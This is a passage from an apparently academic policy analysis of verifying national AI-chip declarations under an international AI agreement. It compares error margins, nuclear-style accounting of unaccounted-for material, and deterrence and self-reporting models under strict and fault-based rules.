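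Finding out who has the chips is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch's data to show that analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Analysts attribute about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. A verifying body with access to sales contracts would presumably do better. Outside estimates can help such a body decide where to look and what to ask, but are far too imprecise to establish a breach.

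### The European margin of 30 percent

European Union law already accepts large errors in one kind of compute report. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow companies to estimate the compute used to train a model by any method, as long as the estimate is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The Commission explains that exact figures can be hard to obtain, for example when a company must make its estimate before training is complete. Companies must also document their assumptions and the uncertainties.

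One of the Commission's two methods multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and their average utilization. A company should know the first three quite well. Utilization is less certain, and if a company assumed 50 percent but achieved 65 percent, its error would be at the edge of the margin.

This 30 percent margin depends partly on the company's state of mind, even before the question of negligence arises. A company whose estimate turns out to be 40 percent off may still have complied if it honestly judged the error to be below 30 percent. The margin would also be far too wide for a chip register, because it would allow an error of 300,000 H100-equivalents in a total of 1,000,000.

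### False alarms and missed chips

Once the verifying body knows how accurate its measurements are, it can calculate what share of errors a given margin covers. The usual measure of accuracy is the standard deviation, the typical size of an error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds are smaller than one standard deviation and about 95 percent are smaller than two.

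The main concern in an agreement that limits computing capacity is chips that a state has left out of its declaration. The verifying body can therefore use a one-sided test, which flags a declaration only if the body's own figure exceeds the declared one by more than the margin.

In this example, an honest state has 40 sites, and the verifying body checks each one every quarter, which makes 160 reports a year. The errors are independent and normally distributed. The table shows the results for three error margins. The last column gives the chance of catching a site that has left out chips equal to three standard deviations.

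| Margin in standard deviations | Chance of a false alarm per report | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the missing chips in one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.6 | 84% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 1.6 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.2 | 50% |

Under an absolute rule with a margin of two standard deviations, this honest state would be in breach three or four times a year, and would have only about a 3 percent chance of a year without a breach. With a margin of three, it would be in breach about once in five years. But a site that hid three standard deviations' worth of chips would then pass half of its checks, because the hidden amount would equal the margin and the result would depend on whether the measurement error was positive or negative.

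The middle row reflects nuclear practice. In its glossary of inspection terms, the IAEA says it generally sets the probability of a false alarm low, for example at 1 percent, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. The glossary lists 20, 50 and 90 percent as common targets for the probability of detection. With a 1 percent probability of a false alarm, a hidden amount must be at least 3.6 standard deviations to have a 90 percent chance of being detected.

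More accurate measurement reduces both false alarms and missed chips, whereas changing the margin reduces one only by increasing the other. If the standard deviation is 100 chips per site, 300 hidden chips equal three standard deviations. If better records cut it to 50, the same 300 chips equal six, and a check with a margin of three standard deviations detects them 99.9 percent of the time. Repeated checks also help. If each quarterly check has a 50 percent chance of detecting the hidden chips, four checks have a 94 percent chance of detecting them at least once.

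All this assumes that the errors are independent, and many would not be. If 40 sites each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 100, the standard deviation of the national total is only about 630, because many of the errors cancel out. If all the sites use the same wrong conversion table, the errors add up and the standard deviation is 4,000. A shortfall of 10,000 would be practically impossible by chance if the errors were independent, but with the shared table it is only 2.5 standard deviations, and an honest state would occasionally have one. Checking again next quarter would not help, because the conversion table would still be wrong.

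Large blunders don't follow a bell curve. The chance that a state forgets to count a hall of chips doesn't depend on whether its counts elsewhere vary by a few dozen. The false-alarm rates in the table are therefore probably too low for real states. A verifying body could learn the true rates only by testing its methods on sites where it already knows the correct count.

### Percentages, fixed numbers and declared margins

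A percentage is the simplest kind of margin to write into a treaty, and it seems fair because large states have more chips to lose track of. But it also lets them leave more computing undeclared, and the amount that is dangerous does not grow with the size of the state. If a state has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, one percent of them, each running at half its peak of 990 trillion operations a second, would take about 56 hours to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The problem gets worse as stocks grow, and the world's total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

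| Declared stock in H100-equivalents | Margin of 1 percent | Time for chips within that margin to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 468 days |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 23 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 56 hours |
| 15,000,000 | 150,000 | 4 hours |

The same percentage is too strict for very small stocks. A state with 500 H100s would be in breach if it overlooked one server with eight of them.

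A fixed number avoids both problems, and drafters can derive it from the limit they want to protect. At half utilization, about 260 H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the 90 days between two registers, so a margin below 260 would keep tolerated errors too small for a forbidden run within one quarter. However, about 64 H100-equivalents could perform the same number of operations in a year.

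A margin of 260 is demanding for a large state, since it is only 0.026 percent of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. To keep false alarms as rare as in the bottom row of the first table, the standard deviation of the national total could be no more than about 87. With 40 sites of equal size and independent errors, the standard deviation at each site could be no more than about 14 in 25,000. Good lists of serial numbers might be that accurate, but estimates from power or sales could not be, so a fixed margin this narrow makes sense only for a physical count.

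A third option is to let each state declare its own margin, for example 1,000,000 H100-equivalents plus or minus 2,000. The state knows its records best, and some of its sites may be much harder to count than others. But if a wider margin has no downside for the state, every state has a reason to ask for one, either to protect itself against honest mistakes or to hide chips. The verifying body could not tell from the request alone which reason a state had.

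Drafters can discourage wide error margins. If the agreement caps national capacity, the upper end of the declared range could count toward the cap. With a cap of 1,000,000, a state that declares 980,000 plus or minus 15,000 would have only 5,000 left to build. If it narrowed the margin to 2,000, it would have 18,000. This gives a state a reason to improve its records only if it is near the cap. The agreement could also require more frequent inspections for states that declare wider margins.

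The verifying body can also check declared margins against past discrepancies. If a state has stated its standard deviation correctly, about 7 of its 160 yearly discrepancies should exceed two standard deviations in either direction. If none does, the declared figure is almost certainly too large, because with a correct figure that would happen less than once in a thousand years. This check needs enough sites and mostly independent errors, and it has to allow for the inspectors' own errors.

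A combination may work best. The verifying body would set a margin for each measurement method, based on tests, and a fixed ceiling would limit the national total. A state could ask for a wider margin at a particular site if it gave its reasons.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way to deal with small differences between books and reality. They calculate "material unaccounted for", usually shortened to MUF, which the European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. Inspectors start from the last physical inventory, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with a new physical inventory. The same balance for chips would be:

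Chips unaccounted for = last count + arrivals − departures − certified destructions − new count

The missing 10,000 could be the result of such a balance. Suppose the last count was 960,000 H100-equivalents. Since then, 60,000 have arrived, 6,000 have left the country, and inspectors have certified that 4,000 were destroyed. The books should now show 1,010,000, but the new count is 1,000,000.

The balance combines the errors in each of these numbers. If the standard deviation is 300 for each of the two counts and 400 for arrivals, and the other errors are negligible, the standard deviation of the result is the square root of 300² + 300² + 400², or about 580. The missing 10,000 is about 17 times that. Ordinary counting errors can't explain such a large gap, so someone has either made a specific mistake or hidden something.

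The IAEA's agreements with states separate the size of a shortfall from the question of blame. The agency reports how much material is unaccounted for in each area it monitors over a given period, and how accurate that figure is. It does not have to establish what any missing material is for or who took it. According to the IAEA's glossary, however, inspectors can use routine inspections to check information on possible causes, including differences between the shipper's and receiver's records. If the information from the state, including its explanations, is still inadequate, the agency may carry out a special inspection. This process resembles the first stage of the unexplained-discrepancy rule.

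Chips should be easier to account for than uranium. Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, some of which stay behind in pipes and filters, so their records rarely match their stock exactly. With chips, an inspector only has to check whether each one is there. The IAEA calls such a yes-or-no check an attributes test, as opposed to a variables test, which compares a measured quantity with the declared one. Once a state has sorted out the records for chips in transit or under repair, the number unaccounted for should be close to zero, so the tolerated error could be small too. But this accounting depends on accurate supply records, and will miss any chips that were never recorded.

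### Small errors in the same direction

A state could under-declare its compute every quarter and still stay within the margin. Honest random errors should fall on both sides of the true figure, so a long run of under-declarations is suspicious even if each is small. Checking each quarter separately would miss the pattern.

If a site leaves out chips worth one standard deviation, a margin of three standard deviations has only a 2.3 percent chance of catching the omission in any one quarter. Catching it would take an average of 44 quarters, or eleven years.

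A cumulative test detects a persistent shortfall much sooner. Each quarter, the verifying body takes the site's shortfall in standard deviations, subtracts one half and adds the result to a running total, which never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes five. The subtraction normally keeps an honest site's total near zero. If a site is always short by one standard deviation, its total rises by about half a point per quarter and triggers the alarm after about ten quarters, or two and a half years. If errors are independent, the 40 honest sites would together produce about 0.17 false alarms a year, slightly fewer than with the simple margin of three standard deviations.

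The running total shows only that the errors lean in one direction. It does not measure how many chips are missing, because the same hundred chips would be absent from every register. Two and a half years is also a long time to wait when a forbidden training run can take only days. Combining sites can speed up the test. If all 40 sites were short by one standard deviation in the same quarter, the national total would be short by more than six of its own standard deviations, and a single check would almost certainly reveal the shortfall.

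Cumulative tests detect honest errors that always go the same way just as well as they detect hidden chips. The error from a wrong conversion factor, or from a verifying body's overly cautious assumption about utilization, would build up every quarter exactly as the discrepancy from hidden chips does. An alarm is a good reason to recalibrate instruments and compare records. Under an absolute rule, however, an old bookkeeping habit that set off the alarm would count as a breach, even though every individual declaration was within the margin.

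Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls this the attribution problem, since a technical mismatch doesn't show what caused it. If the verifying body treats every bug as a deliberate violation, he expects false positives to collapse the agreement quickly. If states can explain away every anomaly as a malfunction, cheating becomes less risky. He proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which false positives are typical and where they come from, and that they agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. That series could start under any of the four rules, but only the intent rule would require its last step to establish a breach.

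## Models of deterrence under strict and fault-based rules

Under an intent rule, someone who deliberately misreports compute goes unpunished if nobody can prove intent. Economists have a standard way to work out how much this matters. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an influential 1968 article, Becker (1974) assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from their alternatives. Let Y be the offender's income from the offense, f the punishment, p the probability of conviction and U a function that turns income into utility. The expected utility of the offense is then pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For a risk-neutral offender, this simplifies to Y − pf, so p and f matter only through their product.

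The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine that violators have a 25 percent chance of paying. A $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance has the same expected penalty, $1,000, and the government spends less on catching violators.

### A gain of 10 and a sanction of 30

Suppose a state could gain 10 a year by hiding chips, and the sanction is 30. Both are in the same unit, which could be billions of dollars or anything else the government cares about. The verifying body has a 0.6 chance of finding the discrepancy and, if it does, a 0.3 chance of proving intent.

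Under a strict duty, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 30 = 18, which exceeds the gain of 10 from hiding chips. Under the intent rule, it is 0.6 × 0.3 × 30 = 5.4, so the state still gains 4.6 by hiding them. With these probabilities, the sanction would have to exceed 10 / 0.18, or about 55.6, for the intent rule to deter. More inspectors would not solve the problem, because even if they found every discrepancy, the expected penalty would be only 9. With detection at 60 percent and the sanction at 30, inspectors would have to prove intent in more than about 56 percent of the cases they found.

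An honest state in this example has a 5 percent chance each year of a false alarm that it cannot explain. Under the strict duty, with a sanction of 30, it expects to lose 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 a year, which it will count as a drawback of membership. Under the intent rule, it loses only if it is also wrongly found to have acted with intent. If that happens in one such case in a hundred, the expected loss is 0.015 a year, and it would still be below 0.03 with a sanction of 56.

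In theory, an intent rule with a sanction of 56 is better than a strict duty with a sanction of 30, because it deters cheating and places almost no burden on honest states. But it requires someone able and willing to impose the larger sanction.

The example also assumes that the state keeps its gain of 10 even if inspectors find the discrepancy. If the discrepancy always led inspectors to the chips, and the state then lost its whole gain, it would gain 10 only in the 40 percent of cases that inspectors miss. Its average gain would be 4, less than the expected penalty of 5.4, so the intent rule would then deter cheating. A duty to surrender undeclared chips at once, with no finding of fault, could therefore provide much of the deterrence of a strict penalty. It would be less effective against a forbidden training run that finishes before the inspectors arrive.

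### Mistaken penalties and missing information

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) explains that punishing innocent parties weakens deterrence, just as letting guilty parties escape does, because honesty then also carries an expected penalty. If ε<sub>A</sub> is the chance of a mistaken acquittal and ε<sub>C</sub> the chance of a mistaken conviction, the net deterrent is (1 − ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>C</sub>)pf. In the chip example every state is under inspection, so p is 1, ε<sub>A</sub> is 0.4 and ε<sub>C</sub> is 0.05. The net deterrent of the strict duty is therefore 16.5 rather than 18. It would fall below the gain of 10 only if honest states had more than a 27 percent chance each year of a false alarm they could not explain.

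According to Polinsky and Shavell, strict rules are easier to apply because the enforcer only has to establish the harm. Under a fault-based rule, the enforcer also has to determine how the party should have behaved and observe how it actually behaved. For a compute declaration, enforcing a strict duty requires a declared number, an observed number and an error margin. Enforcing a negligence rule also requires a standard of good bookkeeping and access to a state's audit records. Enforcing an intent rule requires evidence of what officials knew.

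Enforcers punish less often under fault-based rules, which is an advantage. If everyone meets the standard and the enforcer makes no mistakes, nobody is punished, so it doesn't matter how much harm the punishment would do. This matters a lot between states. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees and even attacks as possible responses to serious violations. These hurt both sides, so ideally the threat alone would deter. A strict duty cannot achieve this while honest states have false alarms. If an agreement had twenty honest members, each with a 5 percent chance per year of a false alarm it couldn't explain, one would be sanctioned each year on average.

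The average loss also understates the risk to an honest government. The expected loss of 1.5 a year comes from a 5 percent chance each year of losing 30, and the chance of that happening at least once in ten years is 40 percent. Polinsky and Shavell find that fault-based rules have a further advantage when people dislike risk, because those who comply bear no risk.

Polinsky and Shavell usually count an offender's gain as a benefit to society, so their ideal fine lets someone break the rule if the gain exceeds the harm. This assumption fits arms control poorly, because the parties to an AI agreement would hardly count a secret training run as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell note that if such gains don't count, society would want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. That requires higher sanctions or better detection under any of the rules.

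### Careful states and simple inventories

Hiding chips is deliberate, but most discrepancies would probably be accidents, which a separate theory covers. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares a rule under which injurers pay for all the harm they cause with one under which they pay only if they failed to take due care. Both rules lead drivers to drive carefully. Under negligence, however, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so may make trips of little value. Under strict liability the driver pays for those accidents too, and so drives less.

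For a compute declaration, the equivalent of driving less is having an inventory that is easier to count. A state can keep its chips at a few large sites or spread them over hundreds, and it can move them rarely or often. Under a negligence rule, a state that audits all its sites properly faces no penalty for the errors that remain, so it has no reason to have fewer sites, as it would under a strict duty. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) illustrates the general problem with an activity that is worth 100, needs precautions costing 80 and still causes damage of 30. Under negligence, someone who takes the precautions gains 20 and goes ahead, although society loses 10.

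Strict liability has this advantage only if the penalty matches the harm. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that the penalty under negligence only has to be large enough, while under strict liability its exact size matters. The sanction of 30 in the chip example is meant for cheating, and a lost shipping paper does much less harm. Suppose each unexplained false alarm costs the other parties 2 in inspectors' time. An extra audit that cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm from 5 to 1 percent would save them 0.08 a year, but it would save the state 1.2 in expected penalties. The state would be willing to pay up to fifteen times what the audit is worth to the others. Not all of that money would be wasted, since better records also allow a narrower error margin.

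Negligence rules can cause overspending too. Shavell assumes that courts can easily tell whether someone took due care. Polinsky and Shavell write that when courts can't, people often take more care than the standard requires, to reduce the risk that a court wrongly finds them at fault. A government that doesn't know what the verifying body considers reasonable would probably do the same.

### True and false explanations

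The 5 percent in the example covers only false alarms that an honest state cannot explain, so the figures for the strict duty apply to a rule that penalizes only unexplained discrepancies. Suppose the state has a 25 percent chance of a false alarm each year and can explain four out of five. Under an absolute rule, which ignores explanations, its expected loss is 7.5 a year rather than 1.5. The expected penalty for cheating is still 18, but the difference between cheating and honesty shrinks to 10.5, just above the gain of 10. Accepting explanations therefore strengthens deterrence, provided that cheats can't explain their discrepancies equally well.

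| Rule | Expected penalty for a cheat | Expected loss of an honest state | Difference | Deters a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 18 | 7.5 | 10.5 | Barely |
| Unexplained-discrepancy, no false story succeeds | 18 | 1.5 | 16.5 | Yes |
| Unexplained-discrepancy, a third of false stories succeed | 12 | 1.5 | 10.5 | Barely |
| Unexplained-discrepancy, half of false stories succeed | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 | No |
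| Intent, accuser must prove it | 5.4 | 0.015 | 5.4 | No |
| Intent, accused must disprove it | 14.4 | 0.75 | 13.7 | Yes |

In the last row, the verifying body presumes intent after any unexplained discrepancy. The assumption is that cheats fail to disprove intent in 80 percent of cases and honest states in 50 percent. With the burden on the accused, the intent rule works almost like a strict duty, both in deterring cheats and in penalizing honest states. A negligence rule could fall anywhere between a strict duty and an intent rule. It would deter cheating only if the accuser could show a lack of care in more than about 56 percent of the hidden clusters it finds.

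A government that plans to hide chips can also prepare an innocent explanation. It could hide no more chips than an honest state might plausibly lose, let a contractor keep poor records for a few years beforehand, and put the chips in a hall next to a declared site so that it can "discover" them when asked. Suppose these preparations cost 2 and give the explanation an even chance of success. The state then expects 10 − 2 − 9 = −1 from cheating. Cheating is still the better choice, because the state would lose 1.5 a year to false alarms if it were honest.

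Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a game and not just a statistical test because the inspected party can manipulate the data that the inspector sees. How often false stories would succeed is an open question, and Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment as an under-researched topic in the verification of AI agreements.

Explanations are harder to fake when inspectors can check them with their own measurements. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a system for detecting nuclear warheads in orbit. If a first inspection raises an alarm, a second spacecraft inspects the satellite more closely or with a higher dose of radiation to confirm that there is no warhead, so nobody has to rely on the owner's word. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the designers expect at most about ten such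 cases. The equivalent for chips would be a recount by inspectors, which is more convincing than shipping papers but can't show how the chips were used before the recount.

### When inspectors choose too

In Becker's model, an offender faces a given probability of conviction. An inspection game also models the inspector's choices. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with the example of ticket inspectors in Munich. In equilibrium, they check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, which makes paying the fare and dodging it equally attractive.

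His arms control model is similar. A state gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it. Inspectors miss a violation with probability β, and the state complies if β is below 1 / (1 + d/b). With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 30, this threshold is 75 percent. In the chip example, 40 percent of violations go unpunished under the strict duty, so the state complies, but 82 percent go unpunished under the intent rule, so it cheats. Unlike in the earlier calculation, a punished state also loses its gain, but the result is the same.

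False alarms have a larger effect on the game. If a state always complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, which harm the inspectors as well as the state. The inspectors would do better to stop inspecting, but then the state would do better to cheat. In the only equilibrium, the state cheats some of the time. By Avenhaus's formula, the state in the chip example cheats about 0.4 percent of the time if the inspectors value catching a violation rather than missing it 20 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, and 2 percent of the time if they value it only 4 times as much. An absolute rule could make this problem worse, because each false alarm would then be a formal accusation against an honest government.

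Inspectors can avoid this problem by committing to an acceptable probability of false alarms and announcing it in advance, which amounts to publishing the error margin. In this game, which Avenhaus calls the inspector leadership game, they always inspect. They choose the lowest probability at which the state gains nothing by cheating, and the state complies.

For chips, the result depends heavily on the rule about fault. Suppose the honest state has 40 sites and makes 160 reports a year, and that hiding chips worth three standard deviations at one site would bring a gain of 10. Under a strict duty with a sanction of 30, a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations is narrow enough to deter this, and the honest state would have a false alarm roughly once in fifty years. Under the intent rule, only three in ten discoveries lead to punishment, so the margin has to shrink to about 2 standard deviations,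 and the honest state would have three or four false alarms a year. Each would do it much less harm than a breach, but it would face far more investigations. A state could also choose to hide a smaller amount, so the margins in a real agreement would have to be narrower under both rules.

Publishing the margin helps deter cheating, but publishing a list of acceptable explanations might weaken deterrence, because a cheat could use the list to prepare an excuse. The verifying body could instead publish what evidence it will collect itself.

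Avenhaus and his collaborator Morton Canty also studied the timing of inspections. In a model Avenhaus describes, a violator's profit grows steadily until inspectors detect the violation. The profit from hidden chips probably doesn't grow steadily, since a training run yields most of its value when it is finished.

### What a finding of fault reveals

A breach can damage a person's reputation as well as lead to sanctions, and *Social Norms and Legal Design* (Deffains and Fluet, 2015) adds this effect to the standard theory. In its model, some people follow a social norm out of conviction, and others only want to look as if they do. Being convicted of a fault-based offense carries more stigma because it reveals reprehensible behavior, whereas a conviction for a strict offense reveals only that someone committed a harmful act, not the circumstances. The added stigma deters people at no cost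 to the enforcer.

In the chip example, a breach of the strict duty is weaker evidence of cheating than a breach of the intent rule, especially when few states cheat. If one state in ten hides chips, 57 percent of the states that breach the strict duty are cheats, compared with 98 percent of those that breach the intent rule. If only one in fifty does, the shares are 20 and 88 percent, and a government accused under the strict duty can truthfully reply that most states in its position were innocent.

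Stigma would have to be severe to make the intent rule an effective deterrent without other changes. With a 0.18 chance of punishment, the state's reputational loss from a finding of intent would have to exceed 25, on top of the sanction of 30.

In Deffains and Fluet's model, if nobody cared about reputation, strict offenses would be preferable whenever assessing fault costs anything. Fault-based offenses do better when the norm is strong, fault is cheap to assess and convictions are rare. With compute declarations, fault would be expensive to assess and no norm of accurate reporting exists yet, which both favor a strict duty, at least in the first years. It is unclear how far a theory about people's self-image applies to governments. Some would care what allies and trading partners think of them, but others might be praised at home for outwitting a rival.

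### Penalties that no court can collect

The models above assume that a penalty follows detection. A domestic court can seize an offender's money, but no court could collect a fine of 30 from the United States or China, so the other parties would have to decide whether to impose sanctions and bear part of the cost. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis of AI verification at detection and leave open what response would deter a violation.

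Becker saw a version of this problem in ordinary courts, where judges or juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. In the chip example, the strict duty has a net deterrent of 16.5 if the parties always impose the sanction of 30. If they impose it only half the time, because they suspect an honest mistake, the net deterrent drops to 8.25 and cheating becomes worthwhile. A sanction of 20 that they always impose deters better, with a net deterrent of 11. This undermines the case for an intent rule with a sanction of 56, and more generally the advice to save on inspections by raising penalties. Polinsky and Shavell give another reason against a single harsh penalty. If every breach carries the same sanction of 30, a state that has decided to hide 6,000 chips faces no extra penalty for hiding 60,000.

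Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a sanction that countries could carry out. Two countries agree to pause AI development, and if one finds the other cheating, it resumes the race. In his illustrative example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, 1.0 in a race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The threat is credible because racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6). When Gan instead assumes that a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leading country would at first rather wait than respond, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating.

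Gan assumes that every finding is true and says that false findings could make agreement harder. Suppose a country sees a discrepancy and doesn't know whether its rival is cheating. By Gan's payoffs, it gets 1.0 if it resumes the race, whether or not the rival is cheating. If it waits, it gets 0.6 if the rival is cheating and 2.5 if the rival is honest. It should therefore resume the race only if it is at least roughly 79 percent sure that the rival is cheating. In the chip example, whether one state in ten or one in fifty cheats, a finding of intent would make it that sure, but a breach of the strict duty would not.

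This supports graduated responses like those that Baker and colleagues propose, with drastic steps such as ending the agreement reserved for cases where there is evidence about the cause. A government's failure to report a violation could provide such evidence without access to secret files. Baker and colleagues also suggest that governments could have a duty to report violations on their territory, which they should notice before any international inspector does. If a government failed to report a large hidden cluster, others would have some reason to think it was complicit. They would have less reason to think so if the cluster was small and a company had concealed it from its own government.

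Collecting evidence also takes time, which matters in Gan's model because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat needs less and less time to catch up. His example agreement can hold until month 18.9 if countries can respond to a finding at once, but only until month 10.9 if an inquiry into intent delays every response by two months. A sixty-day period for explanations would cause the same delay, unless the other country could start preparing its response on the first day.

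## Models of when a state corrects or hides its own mistake

In the models above, inspectors discover the error, but a state will often notice its own mistake first. For example, an official comparing two spreadsheets in March may see that January's register left out a hall of chips, while nobody abroad suspects anything. Whether the government then corrects the mistake depends largely on how much doing so would hurt it compared with staying silent.

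*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds the choice to report oneself to Becker's model of law enforcement. A violator that reports itself always pays a charge r, while one that stays silent pays a penalty s with probability p. A risk-neutral violator reports itself whenever r ≤ ps. If the charge is exactly ps, a violation costs the violator as much on average as it would without self-reporting, so deterrence is unchanged, but enforcers no longer have to look for the violators who come forward. Malik independently concluded in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993) that self-reporting can save monitoring costs.

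Honest errors are often smaller than a hidden cluster, so suppose inspectors have only a 0.2 chance of finding an undisclosed error. If the penalty is 30, the expected penalty for silence is 6, and the state will disclose a known error if the charge for doing so is below 6. A risk-averse government would accept a somewhat higher charge to avoid the risk of the full penalty.

Kaplow and Shavell note that some violators stay silent because they know they are unlikely to be caught. With a single charge of 5, a state will disclose only errors that inspectors have more than a one in six chance of finding. It might therefore stay silent about a forgotten data hall in a remote place.

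These models also assume that the violator has already benefited, whereas a state with a hidden cluster may still expect to gain from it. If the further gain is 10 and the expected penalty is 18, given a 0.6 chance of discovery, staying silent is worth 10 − 18 = −8, so the state would disclose the cluster only if the charge for disclosing were below 8. Once the training run is over and there is nothing more to gain, the state would disclose at any charge below 18. A government facing these odds should not have hidden the cluster in the first place, but a new government might inherit one.

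The model implies that if inspectors sometimes make mistakes and everyone who knows of a violation reports it, inspectors punish only innocent people for false reports. For compute declarations, these would be states that the inspectors had misjudged and states that hadn't noticed their own errors.

### Looking for unknown errors

Suppose an internal audit costs 1 and finds an error half the time. Without an audit, the state expects to lose 0.5 × 6 = 3. With one, it expects to pay 1 + 0.5r, where r is the correction charge. It therefore audits only if 1 + 0.5r is less than 3, so r must be below 4.

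With a charge of 5, the state would disclose the errors it already knows about, but it would not look for others, because an audit would raise its expected cost to 3.5. The state pays for every audit, including those that find nothing, so each error it finds costs it 2 in audits on top of the charge.

States with good records have even less reason to look for errors. If an audit finds an error only one time in ten, the state spends 10 on audits for each error it finds, and it won't look even if correction is free. Free correction is enough to make the state look only if an audit's chance of finding an error is above one in six. This may matter less than it seems, because audits of accurate records are also worth less to everyone else.

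An audit can also create evidence against the state. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) models a company that has to investigate its pollution before it can fix it. The investigation makes the regulator more likely to learn of the damage, for example from internal documents or a whistleblower. Under strict liability, the company investigates too little, for two reasons. First, it may find damage that is too expensive to repair, and having investigated makes it more likely to be fined for that damage. Second, it undervalues worthwhile repairs, because it compares their cost with the fines it would expect if it had never investigated, which are lower than the harm. A negligence rule that excuses damage not worth repairing solves only the first problem.

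In the chip example, the risk of audit papers leaking might raise the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.4. This would make the state more willing to disclose an error it has found, but would give it no reason to look for one. Staying silent about a known error would then cost the state 12, so it would disclose the error for any charge below 12. But it would start an audit only if the charge were below 4, because not looking costs it only 3. If the agreement has no discount for self-correction, an audit raises the state's expected cost from 3 to 7.

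The state could get around this by correcting the error quietly, adding the forgotten chips to its next register as if they had just arrived. If this left a 5 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss would be 1.5, or 1.75 including the audit, which is less than the expected loss from not looking. The register would then be accurate, but the other states would probably never learn that the chips had been running unobserved. To prevent this, the verifying body would have to match every new entry with a recorded arrival, or the charge for an open correction would have to be below 1.5.

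### Governments that monitor companies

Many errors will originate with companies, and some companies will hide chips from their own government. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, raised a similar problem for employers. American law has traditionally held a company strictly liable for its employees' wrongdoing, even if the company tried to prevent it. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain that under this rule, monitoring lowers a company's liability by deterring some employees but raises it by exposing the wrongdoing that still happens.

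Suppose companies in one country would set up ten unregistered clusters if their government didn't monitor them. Other states have a 0.2 chance of finding each cluster, and the government pays a penalty of 30 for each one they find. Its expected penalty is therefore 60. If the government monitors the companies, they set up only eight clusters, but its records and investigations raise the chance that other states find each one to 0.4. The expected penalty rises to 96, so the government is better off not monitoring, even if monitoring is free.

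A correction discount can reverse this. If monitoring revealed all eight clusters and the government could report them at a penalty of 5 each, its total penalty would be 40. Arlen and Kraakman also consider keeping strict liability but cancelling monitoring's effect on the expected penalty. The law could protect audit papers from use as evidence or lower the penalty for companies that monitor. With a penalty of 15 per cluster for a government that monitors, the expected total falls to 48. Protecting the papers is less promising between states, since another country's intelligence service could still read them and tell inspectors where to look.

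Arlen and Kraakman conclude that neither strict liability nor liability for failing in a duty is best for every purpose. Strict liability is usually better for prevention, because a company knows which precautions suit it and a court would have to guess. Liability for failing in a duty is usually better for monitoring, investigation and reporting. It also makes a company's threats against its own staff more credible, because employees otherwise know that the company may prefer to keep quiet about what it finds. An operator with undeclared chips could likewise count on its government's silence if reporting them left the government 30 worse off.

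Oded (2010), in *Inducing Corporate Compliance*, is less worried about these perverse effects and had not yet seen empirical evidence of them. An internal investigation helps a company avoid repeating a mistake, and it can prove that the company is innocent. Both benefits apply to states. If the records from an audit saved a state 0.75 in penalties wrongly imposed because of inspectors' mistakes, the state would audit at any charge below 5.5, rather than only below 4. Audits may therefore be more attractive than the simple example suggests, especially while the verifying body's methods are new and produce many false alarms.

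### When it pays not to know

Under an intent rule, a state isn't penalized for an error it doesn't know about. If an audit finds the error and the state stays silent, its next declaration is knowingly false. The state therefore does better by not auditing, even if correction is free, because the audit still costs 1.

The table compares the four rules when self-correction is free. It uses the same audit and leaves out the effect of audit papers on discovery. Under the unexplained-discrepancy rule, the state can explain four out of five errors after inspectors find them. Under the negligence rule, care includes auditing, and the accuser can prove a lack of care in 60 percent of cases. Under the intent rule, the accuser can prove a knowing falsehood in 30 percent.

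| Rule | Expected cost of not looking | Audit and correct | Audit and stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Unexplained-discrepancy | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Negligence | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Intent | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |

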